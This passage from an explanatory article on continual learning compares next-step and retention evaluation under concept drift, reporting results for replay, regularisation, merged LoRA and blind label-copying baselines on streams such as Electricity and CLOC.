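where L is the loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, F_k is the average squared gradient of the old task's loss with respect to that weight. If the new task pulls on a weight with a steady gradient of size g, the weight settles at a distance of g/(λF_k) from its old value. A weight that is 100 times as important therefore moves a hundredth as far.

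In class-incremental tests, the penalty can preserve the boundary between 0 and 1, but it doesn't help the network draw a new boundary between 1 and 7. Replay can help with this because old and new digits appear in the same update. Van de Ven and colleagues report that regularisation does well in the other two settings but often performs poorly in the class-incremental one.

In the rotated-digit experiment, EWC reached an average accuracy of 55% after one pass, barely above the plain network's 53%. After five passes, EWC reached 61%, while the plain network had dropped to 43%. Unlike replay, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, GEM, uses stored examples to alter any update that would raise the loss on them. It reached 86% after one pass, with a backward transfer of +5 points, meaning that training on later rotations improved accuracy on earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset, increasing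 the number of stored examples from 200 to 5,120 raised GEM's average accuracy from 49% to 65%.

Both replay and regularisation hold a model to its old answers, which becomes a handicap if real drift has made those answers wrong.

A system can also use a retention test to decide whether to adopt an update. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, studied agents with a frozen language model and a changing harness on six kinds of simulated household task. Before adopting a new harness, one version of their system tested it on stored cases from earlier tasks and rejected it if it failed any that the current harness solved. Average forgetting was 2.6% with this check and 10.9% when the system ignored those failures. Final success rates were close, at 61.7% with the check and 63.0% without it. The version without the check scored higher because it did much better on the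 last kind of task, which average accuracy alone would not reveal.

### Memorising 100 tasks

In some applications, the whole purpose is to retain what the model has learned. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model can store a long series of facts in its weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. They did not let the model keep earlier examples, and at test time they did not tell it which set a question came from. After each set, they tested it on every set so far.

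The tests use three purpose-built datasets. Symbol-QA pairs random six-character keys with random four-character values, and LLM-QA asks about invented people, places and things. Both have 100 questions per set. Real-QA has 50 per set, all real questions that the model had failed in five attempts before training. The tests reuse the training questions, so they measure memorisation, and a model that passes might still fail on a paraphrase.

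A prequential score would be almost useless here because every method would score about zero on first encounters, however much it later remembered. A model can't guess a random value before seeing it, and the model's accuracy on Symbol-QA sets it had not yet trained on was zero.

With plain sequential training, the model reached 96% to 98% accuracy on each set right after training on it. By the end, its average accuracy over the three datasets was 1.2%. A model that got everything right on the last of the 100 sets and nothing right on the others would score 1%.

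The researchers then tried several remedies, alone and together. Their form of replay cannot store real examples, so the previous version of the model generates practice examples instead. All the methods in the table below use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Plain training keeps the same matrices throughout. Another remedy, "merged LoRA", adds them into the main weights after each set and starts again with new ones.

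| Method | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Weight regularisation | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Generated replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| Both, with weight regularisation and self-distillation | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

Self-distillation trains the model to keep its predictions on the current questions close to those of its previous version. The full combination averaged 34.9%, compared with 8.1% for the best single method on each dataset. Most of the gain came from combining replay with merged LoRA. On LLM-QA, their separate gains over plain training add up to 7.7 points, but using them together gained 31.0. The other two components helped less consistently. On Real-QA, the full combination scored lower than replay and merged LoRA without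 them, though results varied enough between runs that the difference may be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also measured a memory's half-life, the number of later sets after which accuracy on a set falls below half its initial level. The half-life was one or two sets for plain training and 19 to 32 for the full combination. The combination slowed forgetting, but accuracy still fell as memories aged.

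The matrix covered only the 100 sets, so it did not show that the model had lost much of what it knew before training on them. Before that training, the model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After LLM-QA and Real-QA, versions with replay, weight regularisation and merged LoRA averaged about 13%. Versions that replaced merged LoRA with a method that keeps separate matrices for each set remembered about as many of the taught answers but scored 27% and 29% on the general tests.

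## Whether the new data contradict the old

How much the two scoring methods disagree depends first on whether the new data contradict the old. If an old rule has become wrong, a learner must drop it to predict well, which lowers its score on a retention test. If the old rule is still right, the learner can keep it and also learn the new one.

Suppose a program sorts news articles for a reader who likes politics and dislikes sport. Call this rule A. After 1,000 articles the reader's tastes reverse exactly, and another 1,000 articles follow. The program is right 90% of the time, except on the first 100 articles after the change, when it still follows rule A and is right only 10% of the time. Its prequential accuracy is

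(1,000 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 + 900 × 0.9) / 2,000 = 86%

A retention test at the end scores the program twice on the same held-out articles, once with rule A's labels and once with the reversed labels. The program gets 10% and 90%, an average of 50%. No classifier that receives only the article can average more, because whenever it is right under one rule it is wrong under the other. A coin flip also averages 50%, as does a program that stopped learning after article 1,000. Backward transfer is −80 points for the program that adapted and zero for the one that stopped.

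Suppose the reader's views on politics and sport stay the same, but after 1,000 articles the feed switches to films, which the reader likes, and music, which the reader dislikes. The program guesses at first, so it is right on 50% of the first 100 new articles and 90% of the rest. Its prequential accuracy is 88% whether or not it can still tell politics from sport, because no more articles on those topics arrive. On the retention test, it averages 90% if it has kept rule A and 70% if it has forgotten the rule and guesses.

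| Change | Program | Prequential accuracy | Retention average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes reverse | Adapts | 86% | 50% |
| Tastes reverse | Stops learning | 50% | 50% |
| New topics | Learns them, forgets rule A | 88% | 70% |
| New topics | Learns them, keeps rule A | 88% | 90% |

Only the prequential score separates good programs from bad ones after the reversal, and only the retention score does so after the switch to new topics.

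Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, state the underlying condition formally. Learning without forgetting is feasible only if at least one model has the lowest possible loss on every task. Their idealised learner starts from the set K_0 of all available models and narrows it at each task:

K_t = the models in K_(t−1) with the lowest loss on task t

This procedure never forgets if a shared solution exists. Films and music have one, since a flexible enough model can apply a separate rule to each group of topics. No shared solution exists when tastes reverse. Every model in K_1 follows rule A, so a learner confined to K_1 would stay at 10% while the reversed tastes lasted.

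### What recalling the old rule is worth

Suppose the reader's original tastes return for a further 1,000 articles. A program that has to relearn rule A is again right on only 10% of the first 100, and gets 820 of the 1,000 right. A program that stored the rule and switches to it at once gets 900 right. Over all 3,000 articles, storing the rule raises accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3%.

In practice, the program first has to detect that the old tastes have returned. If that takes 20 articles, recall prevents 64 errors instead of 80. Switching to rule A by mistake adds an average of 0.8 errors for each article sorted by the wrong rule. Five false switches lasting 20 articles each would cancel the gain from one perfect recall.

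The saving also matters less the longer each spell lasts. Eighty predictions are 40% of a 200-article spell, 8% of a 1,000-article spell and 0.8% of a 10,000-article spell. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that an agent can forget even recurring information and still perform well if it relearns it quickly. In the paper's experiments, forgetting was more beneficial in smaller networks.

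A retention test at article 2,000 would not show which program had stored rule A, since both apply the reversed rule and average 50%. To tell them apart, the test would have to indicate which rule was in force or supply a few labelled articles first. A low score on old material therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, as Hetherington and Seidenberg found when they measured relearning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which language models recovered lost abilities after a different prompt or a few old examples. It also describes a trade-off in which a model learns new facts faster when they share a pattern that predicts their answers, but the shift in the model that speeds this learning also keeps the old facts hidden.

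### Both scores on handwritten digits

Cossu and colleagues tested both virtual and real drift on the MNIST digits. For virtual drift, the learner always had to say whether a digit was odd or even, but the digits arrived in five successive pairs, each with one odd and one even. For real drift, all ten digits were present throughout, but the question changed. The five questions were whether the digit was even, above four, a multiple of three, prime (counting one as prime), or between two and five. They ran each scenario ten times, varying the order of the concepts and, for virtual drift, the pairs.

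They compared four methods. One was an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of Hoeffding trees that replaces a tree when that tree's own detector signals drift. The other three trained a small neural network on batches of ten images. The first of these, the plain network, had no protection against forgetting. The second, experience replay, added ten old images from a memory of 500 to each batch. The third, AGEM, a relative of GEM, altered updates that would raise the loss on stored images.

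Some of the questions have more "no" answers than "yes" answers, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of predictions that are right, and p_e is the share that would be right if the model gave each answer as often as it does now but without regard to the image. Four of the ten digits are multiples of three (0, 3, 6 and 9), so if all digits are equally common, a model that always answers "no" is right 60% of the time. Its p_e is also 60%, so its kappa is zero. On the same data, a model that is right 90% of the time and answers "yes" to 40% of images has a p_e of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 and a kappa of 0.79. When the two answers are equally common, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so a kappa of 0.94 means 97% accuracy.

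After the model learned each concept, the researchers tested it on held-out images from every concept so far. This gave 15 kappas, five for concepts just learned and ten for older ones. The average kappa below is the mean of all 15.

| Method | Virtual drift: average kappa | Virtual drift: backward transfer | Real drift: average kappa | Real drift: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
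| AGEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Plain network | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

Under virtual drift, replay and AGEM remembered nearly everything they had learned, while the plain network and the forest forgot most of it. Under real drift, all four methods scored about the same, and none could have scored well. A model that mastered every new question but did no better than chance on the old ones would average 5/15, or 0.33. By the end of the stream, a model that receives only the image has to give the same answer to all five questions about a given digit. If "yes" is always coded the same way, the best set of answers is right 62% of the time.

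Replay had lower prequential scores than the plain network under both kinds of drift. Under virtual drift the difference was small, and AGEM also scored slightly lower; the plain network learned each new pair a little better. Under real drift, the forest did best, AGEM matched the plain network, and replay had great difficulty learning the new question. The figures in the table are consistent with this. Average kappa equals the average score just after learning, with earlier concepts weighted more heavily, plus two-thirds of backward transfer. Under real drift, the score just after learning therefore works out to about 0.95 for the forest, 0.91 for the plain network and 0.84 for replay.

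Replay slows learning here because the tastes have reversed. Just after the change, every article in memory has an old label. If half of each batch comes from memory, the same kind of article appears equally often as "like" and "dislike". For a predicted probability p of "like", the log loss on one example of each is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Replay therefore pulls predictions towards 0.5 until enough new labels have entered the memory.

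The set-up favoured the neural networks, because the researchers told the continual learning methods where each concept began, whereas the forest had to detect the changes itself. They also converted the images into 30 features with UMAP, a method they had fitted in advance to the whole of MNIST. The features therefore already reflected digits that had not yet appeared in the stream, which probably made virtual drift milder than it would be with raw images. Replay still did poorly under real drift, where the old and new answers conflicted however well the features separated the digits.

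Models may forget less on natural streams than in these scenarios. Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, trained networks on rotated digit pairs and found that replay cut average forgetting from 35 to 12 points but lowered accuracy on the final pair from 92% to 88%. When Du trained networks on flight delays in chronological order, forgetting was slightly negative with or without replay, meaning training on later data had improved accuracy on earlier flights.

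### Correcting the memory

Replay can work under real drift if the system corrects its stored examples. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, simulated a user who likes some classes of image and dislikes others, and whose preferences sometimes switch. Their method groups similar stored images into clusters and tracks the latest labels near each cluster. When enough of those labels disagree with the cluster's label, the method changes it to the new majority label.

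They tested the network on all classes after every batch and divided its accuracy by that of a network retrained offline:

| Memory | MNIST, stable tastes | MNIST, changing tastes | CIFAR-10, stable tastes | CIFAR-10, changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Keeps the earliest examples | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Always takes the newest examples | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
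| Corrects its clusters | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When tastes changed, keeping the earliest examples was hardly better than having no memory at all. The offline network still reached 100% on both datasets, which would be impossible if the test had kept the outdated labels alongside the new ones. The test therefore measured retention against up-to-date labels. In the news reader example, the program that adapted to the reversal would score 90% on such a test, and the one that stopped learning would score 10%.

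Old examples can also do harm without being wrong. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) altered the images of classes that a network had already learned, so that each class reappeared with the same name but a different appearance. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger memories worsened the effect of the drift. The researchers suggest that a larger memory holds outdated images for longer. They estimate that 500 new images of a class would replace only about a tenth of its old ones in a memory of 5,000. Their remedy deletes a class's stored images when a statistical test detects a change in the network's uncertainty about the class, then refills the space with new ones. This roughly matched the accuracy of full retraining on the changed classes but needed far fewer labels.

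Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *TiC-LM*, where they trained language models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, one after another. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In one version of replay, every month so far contributed equally to the training text. Compared with training only on the newest month, this lowered perplexity on mathematics questions and answers from the same period by about 5%, but raised it by about 13% on documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Perplexity rose by about as much on older versions of the PyTorch documentation, so replay didn't help the model remember those either. The researchers think replay gave too much weight to pages from before the library existed. Those pages don't contradict the documentation, but they take up training that more relevant text could have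 used.

### Damage to rules that are still right

Training a model on contradictions can also damage its unrelated knowledge. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-J 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were new but contradicted nothing, ordinary training left the small GPT-2 with about 93% accuracy on the original 2,000. Training it next on 1,000 statements that contradicted the later facts drastically reduced its accuracy on the original facts, although none of the statements concerned them. Even 10 to 100 contradictions could push accuracy below 60%.

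Part of the damage may have come from longer training, since the models needed twice as many passes to learn contradictory facts when the researchers adjusted all the weights. But the models also lost old facts when the researchers used LoRA, even with the same training settings for both kinds of fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact turned correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away in a network of facts. The effect extended further in larger models.

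The best reason to run a retention test after real drift is that some of what the model learned may still be correct. If the news reader's preferences reverse on politics and sport but not on films, the program should still sort film stories correctly, even after a period when none arrive.

### The proposal to combine the two fields

Cossu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both scores, because each reveals failures that the other does not. They call the combined field streaming continual learning. Such a system should adapt quickly to real and virtual drift, detect drift by itself, learn from one or a few examples, build layered representations, and retain knowledge selectively. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* suggests one design, based on a theory of human memory, that pairs a fast learner with a slow one. The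 fast learner follows the current concept, while the slow one consolidates what recurs and supplies the fast one with useful features.

The proposal is still mainly a research programme, and Cossu and colleagues write that a unified method doesn't yet exist. Gomes, Cossu and colleagues (2026) set out the same five aims for a meeting at the AAAI conference in January 2026, and the call for papers in *SCL@ECML2026* (Workshop on Streaming Continual Learning, 2026) describes the framework as emerging.

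The main objection is that retaining an invalid rule has no value unless the rule returns. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that much information is useful only for a time, and that losing it afterwards is not catastrophic. Cossu and colleagues accept that some forgetting is desirable, but they would still track accuracy on outdated concepts because the changes can be informative. That reasoning fails when the new rule exactly reverses the old one, because accuracy on the old rule is then always one minus accuracy on the new one, and testing on the old rule adds no information. When the drift is partial, as it was with the five digit questions, testing on the old rule can add information, but a low score may only mean that the model has learned the new answers. Updating the old test's labels, as Korycki and Krawczyk did, removes that ambiguity.

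Reporting both scores also brings back the problem of dividing a stream into concepts. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026), which evaluates a streaming continual learning method in both ways, holds out the last 2,000 examples of each concept as a test set. Filat, Hussain and colleagues argue in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) that different valid ways of dividing the same stream into tasks can lead to different conclusions about which methods work. Even the prequential curves in the digit experiment depended on how the stream was divided, because Cossu and colleagues restarted their 1,000-example window at every drift.

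## Whether a high next-step score shows adaptation

A prequential score counts correct predictions regardless of how the learner made them, and on some streams a rule that never reads the input scores very well. The best-known case is the Electricity stream (Harries, 1999), which has 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales. The learner predicts whether the price of electricity will rise or fall. Consumption habits, seasons and unexpected events make the data drift, so researchers often use the stream to test adaptation. In *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026), a rule that repeats the last label was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a Hoeffding tree that read every input.

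### Labels that come in runs

The last-label rule is right whenever two successive labels agree. The price falls in 58% of the records, so if the labels were independent, successive labels would agree 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that they agree 85.3% of the time, because rises and falls come in long runs. The labels are autocorrelated, meaning that each one helps predict those that follow. The correlation peaks every 48 records, or once a day.

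A learner can exploit these runs even if the previous label isn't among its inputs, because it trains on that label just before making the next prediction. In a typical neural classifier, each class k has a bias b_k, a number that raises or lowers the class's score whatever the input. After an example with label y, a gradient step of size η changes the biases as follows:

b_y ← b_y + η(1 − p_y)
b_k ← b_k − η p_k for every other class k

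Here p_k is the probability the model gave to class k. The latest label becomes more likely for every input, and repeated training on recent data strengthens the effect. A decision tree that has just restarted has a similar bias, since its few examples may all come from the current run.

Žliobaitė used this to show that a drift detector can raise the score even when its alarms are unrelated to drift. Suppose a classifier ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last restart, and the detector restarts it at random moments. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every record, it always predicts the previous label and is right 85% of the time. In between, accuracy rises with the number of alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues found a similar effect with the Hoeffding tree. Resetting it every 60 records, without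 checking for drift, raised its accuracy from 80.2% to 86.0%.

Only two of the 12 classifiers that Žliobaitė ran on Electricity beat the last-label rule. Six of the 17 accuracies reported in other papers also beat it, one of them on only part of the data. The problem persisted after Žliobaitė's warning. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate that settles near 14.6% and suggests that its steadiness may reflect the model's ability to adapt. That error rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 85.4%, roughly what repeating the last label achieves.

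Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects for how common each label is but not for the order in which labels arrive. On Electricity, the last-label rule has a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the Hoeffding tree. Comparing a model's errors with those of the last-label rule is more informative. The tree makes 30% more errors than the rule, while an adaptive random forest makes 23% fewer. The forest's accuracy of 88.3% was the best on this stream in the 2026 comparison, though an ensemble called leveraging bagging had already reached 88.6% in Žliobaitė's tests.

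Streams differ greatly in how much their label order gives away, as these accuracies from Gower-Winter and colleagues show:

| Stream | Repeats last label | Predicts most common label | Adaptive random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8% | 57.4% | 88.3% |
| Forest Covertype | 91.4% | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| Ozone | 90.2% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| NOAA weather | 68.1% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Rialto | 0.0% | 10.0% | 72.8% |

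On Forest Covertype, repeating the last label beat every learner in the study and every Hoeffding tree result that Haug and colleagues collected for this dataset. The order of the labels can still be informative when this method scores low. Rialto has ten labels, so consecutive labels would match 10% of the time if they were independent and equally common. They almost never match, so a learner could rule out one label at every step.

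### The blind classifier and OverAdapt

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism of continual learning a decade after Žliobaitė's note, in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*. They examined two large streams of photos in time order. The first, CLOC (Continual Localization), has 39 million photos from Flickr, and the model has to predict in which of about 700 places each was taken. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second, CGLM (Continual Google Landmarks), which has several hundred thousand photos of 10,788 landmarks.

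Hammoud and colleagues first tested a "blind classifier", which never receives the photos and predicts the most common label among the last K. On CGLM it was right 50% of the time with K = 1, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC it was right 17% of the time with K = 10, compared with 2%. Photos with the same label evidently arrive in bursts, probably because people upload many pictures from one visit at once.

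The researchers then built a neural network, OverAdapt, to exploit the bursts. They took a large network already trained on a billion Instagram images, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer only on the newest photos. On CGLM, OverAdapt beat the best earlier method by more than 30 percentage points. To measure retention, they tested the final model on held-out photos from the whole stream. They call the result backward transfer, although it is the model's accuracy on those photos rather than a change in accuracy.

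| Training | CGLM next-step | CGLM retention | CLOC next-step | CLOC retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt: newest photos, last layer only | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Newest photos, whole network | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random past photos, whole network | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

The second and third rows start from the same, more modest network, so the difference between them comes from the choice of training photos, not from the Instagram images. Training on the newest photos more than doubled the next-step score on CGLM, but left the network unable to recognise most of what it could before.

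Low retention counts against OverAdapt because landmarks keep their names, so the old labels are still correct. A network that had learned to recognise the Eiffel Tower should do better than 5% on photos of it, even in new weather or from another angle.

### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues leave a gap between training and testing to separate adaptation from label copying. Just after the model has trained on example t, prequential evaluation tests it on example t + 1, whereas near-future accuracy tests it on example t + 1 + S. Both scores are the share of correct predictions over the stream, and they are the same when S = 0.

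Suppose half of a user's mail is spam and each message has a 90% chance of having the same label as the one before. With a gap of S, the last label the filter trained on matches the label being predicted with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.8^(S+1)

This is 90% for S = 0, 55% for S = 9 and 51% for S = 19. At S = 19, copying is barely better than chance, but a filter that has learned which words indicate spam keeps its accuracy unless the concept has changed in the meantime.

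A longer gap leaves more time for real change, so the researchers use the smallest gap S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. This gap is 256 photos on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, which is about 0.04% of the CLOC stream.

The gap reversed the rankings. Networks that trained on the newest photos lost about 70 points on CGLM and fell sharply on CLOC, while those that trained on random past photos kept roughly the same scores and finished well above them. When each method could make several updates per batch, CosineFC, a variant of replay from offline continual learning, scored highest, with 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. It reached 77% on CGLM's retention test. With one update per batch, simple methods scored highest on both streams.

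Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation go together, but their own tests show a looser link. On CGLM, a network trained on half new and half random past photos nearly matched the near-future accuracy of purely random sampling but retained less. Past photos clearly help a model generalise to later ones on these streams, where most labels stay correct. The experiments provide little evidence about streams in which old labels become wrong, as when a reader's tastes reverse.

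The measure has since appeared in the literature on language models, where the survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) includes it among the metrics for online learning.

### Why a forecaster may use the order

Correlations between neighbouring labels can be useful evidence, although Hammoud and colleagues call them "spurious". If a price has been falling all afternoon, that is evidence about the next half-hour, and a forecaster who ignored it would make avoidable errors. Whether a model can fairly use these correlations depends on whether the earlier labels will be available when it has to predict.

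Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, give a theoretical reason to keep the next-step score. They add up the log loss of successive predictions:

−log p(y_1 | x_1) − log p(y_2 | x_2, earlier examples) − … − log p(y_T | x_T, earlier examples)

This total is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and the same learning program. A shorter message means the learner has found more regularity, and patterns in the order of the examples count as much as any others.

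The next-step score also captures how fast a model learns, which a final test can miss. In one experiment, each image combined three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and only the red one determined the label. After 100,000 examples, held-out tests showed no clear difference between a network that received only the red digit and networks that also received the others. But the red-only network's cumulative loss was about 300 nats (units of log loss) lower, because the others had predicted worse during roughly the first 2,000 examples.

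Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, object to test sets for changing data more generally. A test set treats its examples as interchangeable, but in an epidemic, filling in a missing week from the weeks on either side is much easier than predicting next week. They trained a transformer on CLOC that receives the current photo together with the previous 512 photos and their labels. Its weights also change throughout the stream, with replay that presents old stretches in their original order. They scored it on the unfiltered stream, without removing any short-term correlations:

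| Predictor | Next-step accuracy on CLOC |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last label | 12% |
| Transformer with earlier labels but no photos | 18% |
| Transformer with the current photo but no earlier examples | 19% |
| Best earlier method | about 38% |
| Transformer, frozen ResNet image features | 59% |
| Transformer, all weights learned from the stream | 67% |
| Transformer, stronger frozen image features | 70% |

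The best result nearly doubled the previous record, and blind copying can't explain it. Labels alone give 18% and the current photo alone gives 19%, but combining both with the earlier photos gives at least 59%. The model probably matches a new photo to a similar recent one and reuses its location. This helps if the earlier location is already known, but otherwise much of the advantage would probably disappear, because the model looks back 512 photos and the near-future test on CLOC skips 16,384.

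The researchers also tested a stream where copying the last label doesn't work. It had 100 tasks, each with ten randomly chosen kinds of handwritten character and a new assignment of labels. Within a task the characters came in random order, so copying the last label would be right only about 10% of the time. The transformer predicted poorly for the first 20 or so tasks, but after about 30 it needed only a few examples to predict accurately in a new one. A high next-step score on this stream does indicate adaptation to real drift, because the old labels are wrong and the order of the new ones doesn't help predict them.

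### When labels arrive late

On the photo streams, evaluators usually assume that each batch's labels arrive before the next prediction. A doctor may need weeks to establish whether a patient has recovered from surgery, and by then there are new patients. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, therefore changed the protocol. At step t, with a delay of d steps, the following happens:

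1. The model receives a new batch of photos and predicts their labels.
2. The labels for the batch from step t − d arrive.
3. The model trains on the labelled examples it has so far, and may also use the newer photos without labels.

The evaluator scores the predictions from step 1 against the true labels but withholds those labels from the model until they are due. With d = 0, this is ordinary prequential evaluation in batches.

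On CLOC, a network with replay scored 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of that drop. On CGLM, the first 10 steps of delay lowered the score by 7.9 points and the next 90 by only 1.5. The length of the bursts may explain this difference. Ten steps on CGLM are 640 photos, more than the 256 at which the blind classifier becomes useless. On CLOC, 100 steps are 12,800 photos, fewer than the 16,384 at which it becomes useless there.

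Delay can also lower accuracy because the data really have changed, so a drop under delay does not prove that a model was copying labels. On Yearbook, a much shorter stream of dated portraits, men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s. Without delay, the network's accuracy dipped slightly and soon recovered. With moderate delays, it fell further and recovered later. With a delay of 100 steps, about a third of the stream, overall accuracy was 34 points lower.

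New unlabelled photos can sometimes make up for late labels. Botos and colleagues tried 12 existing methods that learn from unlabelled data, and none beat plain replay with the same amount of computation. A method that replays old labelled photos resembling the newest unlabelled ones did better. On CGLM, it recovered all the accuracy lost when labels arrived 10 steps late and 87% when they arrived 100 steps late. On CLOC, it recovered 33% and 16% at the same delays, and on Yearbook almost nothing.

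Accuracy on Electricity is also sensitive to delay. When Gower-Winter and colleagues updated the adaptive random forest only once every 50 records, or about once a day, its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%. The last-label rule scored 84.8%, but the comparison is unfair because the rule still received every label immediately. On the weather stream, where repeating the last label is a poor strategy, the same restriction lowered the forest's accuracy by less than one point.

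### When the stream doesn't wait for training

Ordinary prequential evaluation also pauses the stream while the model trains, so a method can take any amount of time between predictions. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the stream running during training. If a method needs k times as much computation as the stream allows per step, it finishes an update only once every k steps. Meanwhile, the old version of the model keeps making predictions, and the method never trains on the k − 1 batches that arrive during the update. Under label delay, by contrast, the model eventually trains on every batch.

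They set the speed of the stream so that simple replay could just keep up, and tested seven methods on CLOC:

| Method | Relative cost | Next-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | 1⅓ | 18.7% |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.1% |
| MIR | 2½ | 11.9% |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.6% |
| GSS | 6 | 9.1% |

ACE, LwF and RWalk change the training objective to limit forgetting. MIR and GSS choose replay examples more carefully, and PoLRS runs three copies of the model to set the learning rate. The methods that need more computation are almost always less accurate.

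To test whether faster computers would help the methods that need more computation, the researchers slowed the stream until each method could train on every batch. They gave simple replay the same computation in the form of extra updates. Replay still won every comparison, by 17 points over GSS and 9.5 over PoLRS. RWalk beat ordinary replay on the slow stream only when replay did not get the extra updates.

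These are next-step scores on CLOC, so slow methods may score lower partly because they miss the latest burst of photos. Near-future accuracy removes the advantage of having just seen that burst, and by that measure simple replay was still among the best methods on CLOC when Hammoud and colleagues allowed one update per batch.

A method can learn quickly and retain what it learned earlier even when computation is limited. Prabhu and colleagues store a frozen network's features for every past photo and predict a new photo's label from the labels of the most similar stored photos. Adding a photo takes no gradient step, and a lookup among about 40 million takes a few milliseconds. When competing methods were limited to one replay update per batch, this method beat them on next-step accuracy by 35 points on CGLM and 5 on CLOC, and on retention by 20 points on both. It depends on good features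 from the start, and if the labels of old photos changed, it would keep returning the outdated ones.

### What a next-step score needs beside it

Žliobaitė recommended that anyone testing on autocorrelated data at least report the score of the last-label rule, but that baseline alone isn't enough for every stream. Results on Ozone should be compared with always predicting the most common label, since the adaptive random forest's 92.3% there is no better. On CLOC, the baseline should be the most common label among the last ten, which does better than the last one alone. On Electricity, the label from the same time the day before is another natural baseline. Testing a complex model without its inputs, as with the transformer that received no photos, shows how much it can get from the label sequence.

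The blind rules should receive labels with the same delay as the model. The main score should use the label delay and computation expected in practice, with the delay measured both in examples and in hours or days. If the price of the last half-hour is known in time, a model forecasting on the Electricity dataset should get full credit for using it. A second score, with labels delayed long enough that the blind rules do no better than chance, then indicates how much of the model's accuracy depends on very recent labels.

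Even at that gap, a good model that has stopped learning may score high. To show adaptation, the updating model also has to beat a frozen copy of itself on data from after a change. Bornschein and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CLOC by stopping weight updates at various points while still supplying recent examples. Continued updates still improved predictions even after 10 million photos. Because the frozen versions also received recent labels, the extra accuracy must have come from the later weight updates.

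## The case for detecting a change and then reacting

The designer of a model that keeps learning has to choose how far back its training data should go. While a stream is stable, more data are better. Suppose 40% of a certain kind of message is spam, so a filter should let that kind through. If the filter follows the majority among the last 11 such messages, it has about a 25% chance of learning the wrong rule. With the last 101, the chance falls to 2%. A filter that always trains on a short window runs the higher risk even when nothing changes. A long window reduces that risk but, as in the FLORA programs, slows the reaction to a change.

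With a drift detector, a system can train its model on all the data since the last alarm and discard old data only when there is evidence that they are out of date. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* calls this informed adaptation, as opposed to blind adaptation, which forgets old data at a constant rate whether or not drift has occurred.

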